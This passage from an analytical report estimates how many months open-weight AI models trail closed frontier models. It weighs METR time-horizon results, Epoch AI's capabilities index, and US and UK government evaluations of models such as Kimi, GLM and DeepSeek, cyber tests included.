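| o1 | 41 min | 38 min | −7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | +7% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | +56% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 57 min | +37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

Estimates for weaker models fell and those for stronger models rose, which made the trend steeper. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell to about 4.3 months. Figures copied before METR's March 2026 correction can differ somewhat.

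METR published no TH1.1 figures for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b or Kimi, so comparing Kimi's 58 minutes with the newest figure for a closed model mixes results from two different tests. The next table shows how this affects Kimi's lag, using a doubling time of 4 months to convert score gaps into months.

| Measure of Kimi's lag | Closed models on TH1 | Closed models on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
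| First match | 6.7 months (o3, o4-mini) | 8.4 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Last beaten | 8.4 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 11.1 months (o1) |
| Score gap to GPT-5 | 5.0 months | 7.5 months |
| Score gap to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 6.3 months | 8.1 months |

Each lag in the right-hand column is about 2 to 3 months longer, although the models are the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 56% between the suites, which equals 2.6 months of progress at 4 months per doubling. The first-match lag grew because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon went from two minutes shorter than Kimi's to two minutes longer.

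Mixing the suites can also shorten the lag. The first DeepSeek-R1 had a horizon of 27 minutes on TH1, 3.0 months behind the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That Claude model's horizon is only 20 minutes on TH1.1, so when R1's TH1 result is compared with closed models' TH1.1 horizons, the first to match it is o1 and the lag falls to 1.5 months. Mixing overstates the lag when open models with horizons near an hour are compared with the closed frontier of late 2025, which is the comparison people are most likely to make.

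Without a run of Kimi on TH1.1, it is unknown how far the mixed score gap overstates Kimi's lag. If Kimi's horizon had risen by the same factor as GPT-5's, the gap to GPT-5 would still be 5.0 months. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the closed model closest to Kimi on TH1, gained only 7%. The same gain would have put Kimi's horizon at about 62 minutes and the gap to GPT-5 at 7.1 months, almost as large as the mixed figure, so the TH1 figure could be too low. The first-match lag would have stayed at 6.7 months in either case.

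### The 16-hour ceiling

TH1.1 soon became too easy for the best closed models, and by February 2026 METR described it as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it said only that the model's time horizon was likely at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. TH1.1 has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. If an agent succeeds on most of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR found that reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. If horizons double every 4 months, cutting only the closed model's horizon by 35%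 would shorten a score gap by 2.5 months.

Even below the ceiling, newer closed models no longer always scored higher than older ones. METR measured GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 6 hours 34 minutes and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, at 5 hours 42 minutes. It ran GPT-5.2 at OpenAI's "high" reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 at "xhigh", so extra reasoning effort can't explain the older model's higher score.

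The ceiling affects the score gap more than the first match. Suppose METR had tested an open model in May 2026 and found a horizon of 6 hours. With a closed frontier of at least 16 hours and a doubling time of 4 months, the score gap would be at least 5.7 months, with no upper bound. The first match would still be GPT-5.2. TH1.1 could have measured an open model well behind the frontier, so the ceiling doesn't explain why METR has no newer open-weight results.

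### What METR has measured since Kimi

METR's update log lists eight newly measured models between Kimi's result and 8 May 2026, all of them closed: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview. In June METR measured another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11 hours 18 minutes.

METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model for a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. Some closed models also go unmeasured. METR's list of recent models without a horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, but no open-weight model.

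METR hasn't said why open-weight models in particular dropped out of its record. Two of its general reasons for not measuring a model probably apply to them. A model that trails the closed frontier is less likely to be the first to pose a new autonomy risk, and an open model takes extra work because METR must first find a suitable provider. Poor results probably aren't the reason, since METR published horizons of a few minutes for the Qwen models.

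Kinniment and colleagues introduced the next suite, TH2, in their November 2026 update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and others that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. No open-weight model has a known TH2 horizon.

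Measuring an open-weight model's lag on TH2 would also require TH2 results for closed models from several months earlier. Otherwise the comparison would mix suites, as comparing TH1 with TH1.1 does. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising with human time at the same rate on tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, a small difference between an open and a closed model would look like a lag of many months.

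### Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4

METR hasn't published horizons for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, or Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The best open-weight horizon in METR's record is still Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes. Going by that record alone, open models are almost 20 months behind as of 5 December 2026, since o3 and o4-mini had passed 58 minutes in April 2025. But METR published no open-weight results for most of that time, so the figure is almost no guide to what open models can now do.

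Outside estimates have to rely on other tests. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release on a general index of AI progress. If its lag on long software tasks were the same, a doubling time of 3.6 months would make its horizon about 1.8 times shorter than that of the closed frontier. METR has not tested the assumption behind this estimate for any 2026 open model.

The assumption can be checked against one earlier case, the first DeepSeek-R1. Raschka's index puts it 130 days (4.3 months) behind, while METR's June 2025 data give 3.0 months by first match and 4.3 by last beaten. The agreement is encouraging, but R1 did much worse on METR's machine-learning research tasks, so a model can keep up on a general index and still fall behind on longer agentic work.

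Others convert index scores directly into hours by extrapolating from models that have both an index score and a METR horizon. Naam (2026) objects to this practice in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

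A constant error of that kind would not change the lag, however large the error was. Naam argues that the discrepancy is growing, which would inflate the newest models' results most and have some effect on the lag. But his comparison is with messy work inside companies, while METR's tasks are cleaner and have clear criteria for success. Kimi K3 could reach the extrapolated horizon on METR's suite and still manage only much shorter tasks in a real company.

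## Epoch AI's index comparisons

Epoch AI works mainly from existing benchmark scores, so it can estimate a lag for open-weight models that METR never measured. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines those scores into one number per model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and the list has since grown to at least 50.

### Putting different tests on one scale

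Few models have taken the same set of benchmarks. The index handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Every model m has a capability C, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by

expected score = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

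Epoch AI can compare models that have no benchmarks in common by using other models that were tested on several. Suppose one model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, the model is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard one's, so the two benchmarks are about 28 points apart. A second model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third that scores 50% on the hard one are therefore also about 28 points apart, although they were never given the same test. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

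The fit uses no release dates, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that capability rises roughly linearly over time. This gives some justification for converting index points into months.

### How much of the index is agentic

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists several tests of long agentic work, including SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) and METR's time horizons. Judging by what each benchmark tests, about 15 of the roughly 50 require many steps with tools. The rest range from advanced mathematics to older quizzes such as TriviaQA.

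The agentic share of any one model's score can be higher or lower than that. A model needs only four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, and none has to come from an agentic benchmark. An open model that nobody has tested as an agent can therefore rank well because of its math scores.

Epoch AI also computes a version of the index from software-engineering benchmarks alone, which can reverse the general ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software version. Epoch AI has not published an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on the software version, so its estimates from the general index are only indirect evidence of the lag on long software tasks.

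### From a year to four months

Epoch AI's first estimate, in a 2024 report, was that open-weight models trailed closed models by about a year. That report predates the index, so its estimate isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap varied a lot over that period. It closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

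Epoch AI repeated the comparison for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of 4 months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The 4-month estimate is well within the interval for the earlier estimate of 3.5 months. Epoch AI also switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days, so the two estimates are poor evidence that open models fell further behind.

### The 2026 calculation

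For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the highest-ECI open-weight model released by then. It finds the most recent date on which the leader, the model with the top score at the time, was not significantly better than that open model. The lag for the day is the time since that date. This resembles the last-beaten rule, except that the lag runs from the matched leader's last day at the top instead of its release day. The published figure is the average over all the days.

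Epoch AI tests whether one model is "significantly better" than another by resampling its benchmark scores, much as METR resamples tasks, and refitting the whole index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a past leader if it outscores that leader in at least 5% of the refits.

Unlike METR's published intervals, this method compares both models within the same draw, so their shared errors cancel. The open model Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6, and its interval extends 7.7 points above that score, compared with 7.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.9 for Claude Opus 4.7. This similarity suggests that much of the uncertainty concerns the top of the scale and shifts the scores of all recent models together.

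It makes sense to count ties because an open model as capable as a closed one would score lower about half the time by chance, and a strict rule would then treat it as still catching up. In the 2025 analysis, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Epoch AI counted that as a match after about 14 months, which seems fair for a one-point difference.

The 5% threshold is very generous to open models, since one that loses to a closed model in 94% of refits still counts as level with it. Counting such models as level can only shorten the measured lag, and the effect is largest for models with noisy scores. An open model with few benchmark results can therefore appear to catch up because its ECI is uncertain. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher point estimate, the average lag rose from 4 months to 6.

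Six months is the better central estimate. It is also the better figure to compare with lags from METR's horizons, since both use point estimates. The 4-month figure is closer to the earliest time at which open models had plausibly caught up, so it is still useful to a defender who wants to be ready early.

The newer version of the index, introduced in November 2026, gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. Under a 5% rule, Opus 5.5 would tie with Astra, but Fable 5.1 would not, even though it trailed Astra by only about 3 points. For well-tested models, the rule would therefore treat a gap of at most a couple of points as a tie.

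### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro after GPT-5 and before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.5 to 1.6 points above the ordinary versions. The same margin would put GPT-5 Pro between 150.5 and 151.6, just below Kimi K2.6 or level with it.

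The table shows how the lag on Kimi K2.6's release day depends on the last leader that it counts as matching.

| Last closed leader matched | Next leader | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5 Pro, 7 Oct 2025 | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5 Pro (about 151) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 2.4 months |

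The lag is 5.0 months on point estimates, or 6.4 months if GPT-5 Pro was in fact slightly ahead. It falls to 4.3 months if Gemini 3 Pro is counted as a tie, and by almost 2 more months if GPT-5.2 Pro, less than a point higher, is also counted as a tie. Every figure in the column had grown by over a month by 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's period.

Converting the score gap into months gives a longer lag. The best closed score rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, the average gap of 8 points equals about 7 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals about 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI itself compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart.

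All these figures count backward from an open model. *How far behind are open models?* notes that a gap can be assigned either to the date when the closed model reached a given level or to the date when the open model did. Counting forward from each closed model shows how long anyone who needed open weights had to wait for a model that matched its score. The scores in Epoch AI's 2026 data give the following waits.

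| Closed model | Released | First open model to outscore it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (142.8) | 5 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B, July version (145.8) | 7.6 months |
| o3 (147.3) | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 8.4 months |

These waits are longer than Epoch AI's averages partly because an open model has to beat the closed model's score, not just tie it. They also measure only the highest score in each closed advance, while an average over all levels includes lower scores that open models passed sooner, such as those between o1's and o3's. For a defender worried about what a particular closed model can do, the wait for that model's full score is more relevant.

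### The models METR measured

DeepSeek-R1-0528 has an ECI of 142.2, just under o1's 142.8, so its lag by the first-match rule is 5.7 months, the same as by METR's time horizons. Kimi K2 Thinking has an ECI of 145.6. The closed models o3 and o4-mini, the first to match it in METR's record, also have higher ECIs and came out 6.7 months earlier.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's horizons are among the benchmarks in the index and the two measures therefore aren't independent. Kimi K2 Thinking would also have had the same first match with any index score from 143 to 146.9.

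OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a lower ECI than R1-0528, at 140.8, but a longer time horizon. The first closed model to match its ECI was o1, which gives a lag of 8.0 months, compared with 5.3 months from METR's data. The interval for its ECI is 135 to 148, so the order of the two open models on the index could easily be wrong.

Score gaps allow a finer comparison. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The next table uses that rate to predict how many times longer the closed model's horizon should be than the open-weight model's, and compares the prediction with METR's measurement.

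| Open and closed model | ECI gap | Predicted ratio of horizons | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o3 | 5.1 points | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | 4.4 points | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 | 9.2 points | 3.6 | 3.0 |

R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking did worse on METR's long tasks than their scores on Epoch's index predict, and gpt-oss-120b did somewhat better. With time horizons doubling every 4 months, the shortfall equals about 2 months of lag for R1-0528 and between 1 and 2 months for Kimi K2 Thinking. This conversion is rough, and the index has shifted since launch. Refitting it with more data raised o3's score from about 144 in October 2025 to 147 by May 2026. Three models are too few to show whether open models in general are weaker as agents than the index suggests.

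### Cyber tests and Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI's cyber index is closer to long agentic work than its general index is. Many security tests require an agent to find a flaw, write an attack and get it to run, and the general index contains almost no such tests. To build the cyber index, Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks, refits the scale and then scores each model on cyber benchmarks alone (*Domain-specific ECI*).

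*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the underlying scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by the time of the comparison. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

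These data don't show that open models trail by more on cyber than they do in general. The cyber figure of 6 to 7 months compares point scores, so it should be compared with the 6 months that Epoch AI gets for the general index without ties, not with the general figure of 4 months. The cyber figure also counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a US government assessment of the model dated 17 September. GLM-5.3 was therefore less than 5 months behind GPT-5.5 at release, which is the first-match figure if no earlier public model had reached 160.

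GLM-5.3 can also do serious work unaided. In Epoch AI's offline tests, it studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't get it to do the same with Chrome.

Other Epoch AI tests suggest a longer lag than the general index does. Open models trailed by about 7 months on a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, but this visual test has little to do with software. In a more relevant experiment, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with a workspace, a Google account and one attempt per task. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open models struggled even on those. Epoch AI did not convert the difference into months.

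Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a benchmark of long software projects, would measure the lag on such work better than any of these comparisons. But Epoch AI's collection of findings on open models doesn't include a lag measured on MirrorCode.

### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimates understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

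Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, for example. It announced the model in April 2026 as the first able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An early version of the model has a score on Epoch AI's cyber index but not on the general one, so it didn't affect the general lag. Mythos Preview scores 165 on the cyber index, which GLM-5.3 had still not reached in October. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless treat GLM-5.3 as the point when similar abilities reached a model that anyone can download, about five months after the announcement.

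If a closed developer keeps a finished model to itself for three months, its real lead over open models is three months longer than public comparisons can show. Outsiders usually don't know how long a developer kept a model private. Google gave selected partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public 13 days later, on 13 October, but others may have used it before the partners did. Developers of open models also finish their models before releasing them, which matters when comparing what the companies can do but doesn't get the weights to the public any sooner.

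Other errors can make the measured gap too wide. This happens when a new open model has too few benchmark results to be scored. Epoch AI warned of this in October 2025 for the open models gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. In Epoch's May 2026 data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had no ECI a month after the model's release. *How far behind are open models?* identifies another bias. The first model to cross a threshold often got lucky on the test, so if evaluators run more closed models than open ones, closed models will have more of these lucky early crossings.

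Epoch AI has also not updated its general estimate since May 2026, and closed models have improved quickly since then. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, about 15 points above the best score in April. Refits of the index may account for part of the increase, but scores rose about twice as fast as in the previous eight months. If open models have not also started improving faster, they are now further behind than the May figures suggest.

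## Government evaluations in the United States and Britain

Epoch AI's index relies mostly on scores that other organizations collected. Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run the models themselves.

In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about 6 months. On cyber tests alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier.

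CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking the previous autumn and found that it did worse on agentic cyber and software tasks than GPT-5 and even the older Claude Opus 4, but did not state a lag. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi scored 56%, GPT-5 63% and Opus 4 67%. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so Kimi was at least 5.5 months behind on that benchmark, which fits the 6.7 months from METR's time horizons.

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The two comparisons have similar results for now because the leading American models in its charts are closed and the Chinese models it has assessed are open.

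### How CAISI computes the lag

CAISI's method is a simpler relative of Epoch AI's. Every model i has a capability θ, every task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = σ( θ_i − δ_j )

CAISI's formula leaves out the slope that Epoch AI's has for each benchmark, and CAISI fits it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In the V4 evaluation, software engineering makes up a fifth of the result, the same share as each of the other four domains: cyber, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

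CAISI then rescales capability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

CAISI fits one straight trend line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones, using only models that beat every earlier model from their own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The GLM-5.2 assessment starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model trained to reason at length. In the V4 evaluation, the lag was roughly 8 months, the same as V4's distance from GPT-5.

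V4's score has a 95% margin of 28 points. If GPT-5 scored about the same as V4, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the 8.5 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. At that rate, the margin equals about half a month of progress. But it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, which can make a much larger difference.

The fall in CAISI's estimate of the lag, from 8 months for V4 to 6 for GLM-5.2, is poor evidence that open models were catching up. CAISI lists eight benchmarks that both models took. They scored within 3 percentage points of each other on seven, and GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher on the other, a cyber benchmark. Yet CAISI matched V4 to a closed model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. Between the assessments, CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5, and added a second current cyber benchmark.

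The formula also assumes that a more capable model is more likely to succeed on every task. V4 doesn't fit that assumption well. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks but lost to it on the other four benchmarks, including both software benchmarks. The 8-month figure is an average over subjects in which V4 was nearly level and subjects in which it was well behind.

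### The software scores

CAISI's two current software benchmarks give quite different results. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, is public, while PortBench is a private benchmark that CAISI built. In PortBench, an agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests the new version passes.

| Model | Weights | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
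|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | Open | 42% | 75% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Open | 44% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 41% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 60% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 78% | 81% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 80% | 90% |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by 4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 18 on PortBench. CAISI gives no lag for either benchmark, but its scale allows a rough estimate. On PortBench, the odds of success implied by GPT-5.5's score are five times those implied by GLM-5.2's. That is a gap of 278 points on CAISI's scale, or 5.1 months at 54 points a month. GPT-5.5 came out 1.8 months before GLM-5.2, so the total lag is about 7 months. The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified gives about 3 months. Using Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5.5 again gives 7 months for PortBench, but 5 for SWE-bench Verified.

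These estimates use the overall index's rate of improvement, and the formula wasn't designed for partial credit, which PortBench awards. Still, the difference between 7 months and 3 to 5 is sizable. Porting a whole program probably takes longer than fixing one bug, but CAISI doesn't publish how long its tasks take humans. PortBench is also private, so developers can't have tuned their models to it. Either the length of the tasks or the benchmark's privacy could explain the longer lag.

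CAISI ran both benchmarks with the same basic scaffold, a loop called ReAct in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. It allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token sent to it, including repeats, counts another 2%. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 600,000 new ones, with 20 million sent in all, has used 938,000 weighted tokens. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

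### The developers' own figures

CAISI contrasts its estimate of an 8-month lag with DeepSeek's published results, in which V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about 2 months old. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and the abstract-reasoning test. A faulty copy of the model probably does not explain the difference, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

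DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 trails the best models by approximately 3 to 6 months, and compares V4's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The main disagreement is between this estimate and one of 8 months.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6, which would put the lag under 4 months. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 also scored slightly below Opus 4.6 when CAISI ran the public benchmark, so private tasks can't fully explain the disagreement. Z.ai compared the models at similar token consumption, and its agents may have had a better scaffold.

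CAISI's choice of tests is also open to objection, because outsiders can't inspect PortBench and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the results. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses it, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." An evaluator under such pressure could pick benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly.

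CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance rather than selecting benchmarks by their results, so the 8-month figure should not reflect cherry-picking. The chart beside it, however, shows only the benchmarks in the suite where V4 lagged. Later results also weaken the suspicion of bias. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched a model only 4 months older, and AISI found the same match using different tasks.

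### AISI's short tasks and long exercises

AISI's July 2026 study tested the same open models on both short and long tasks, so it can help show whether the lag grows with task length. The 70 short tasks each test a specific cyber skill, at one of four levels from technical novice to expert. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The long exercises, called ranges, are simulated networks that an agent must work through from start to finish. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

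| Open model | Short tasks: closed match | Lag | Long range: closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

Both models lagged further behind on the long cyber range. V4's true lag there could be well over 7 months, because Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the best models on cyber tasks when it was released. AISI reports broadly consistent results on its other ranges.

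Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, interprets the difference as a sign that open models generalize less well than closed ones, even when they look strong. Weaker generalization would matter beyond cybersecurity, since long software projects also require an agent to follow a plan over many steps.

Two models and a few ranges are too little evidence to show that task length matters. If it made no difference, each model would have an even chance of looking worse on the long exercises than on the short ones, so both would look worse about one time in four. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because both models attempted the same ranges. AISI had very few ranges, and in May it still referred to "both our cyber ranges" (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

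The size of the difference is also less certain than it appears. For GLM-5.2, the extra 2.4 months are the time between two consecutive Anthropic releases, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a little more progress could have changed which model it matched and removed the difference. The steps also require different amounts of work. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model can stall at one hard step and never reach the easier ones after it.

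AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks for similar reasons. It adds that a model may stall because it lacks cyber skill as well as because it struggles with long work. AISI also did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks its setup slightly underestimates them. Any such underestimate could be larger on a 20-hour exercise than on a short task, and in scaffold experiments the same model can score quite differently in different setups.

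In the short-task results, however, GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four difficulty levels, so its lag did not grow as the tasks required more expertise. But tasks that require more expertise are not necessarily longer, and only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level.

In software, GLM-5.2's lag also seems longer on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, and two of the three open models with both an Epoch AI score and a METR horizon did worse on METR's long tasks than that score predicted. The lag is probably a couple of months longer on long tasks, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of task length.

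AISI's comparison with 2025 has a similar weakness. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and AISI describes the new range of 4 to 7 months as narrower. The short-task lags of 4 and 5 months are below the old range, but the long-exercise lags of nearly 7 months and at least 7 months fall inside it, so the study shows a narrowing on short tasks only.

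### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the model might rival the best American systems. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them in cyber capabilities. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 only 11. Kimi K3 completed the range in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

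The gap was at least as wide on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the weak cyber results.

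The joint assessment does not estimate a lag in months, and one should not be inferred from its scores. They show the gap between Kimi K3 and the newest closed models, not the age of the closed model it matches. The agencies also placed Kimi K3 on their cyber chart using ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

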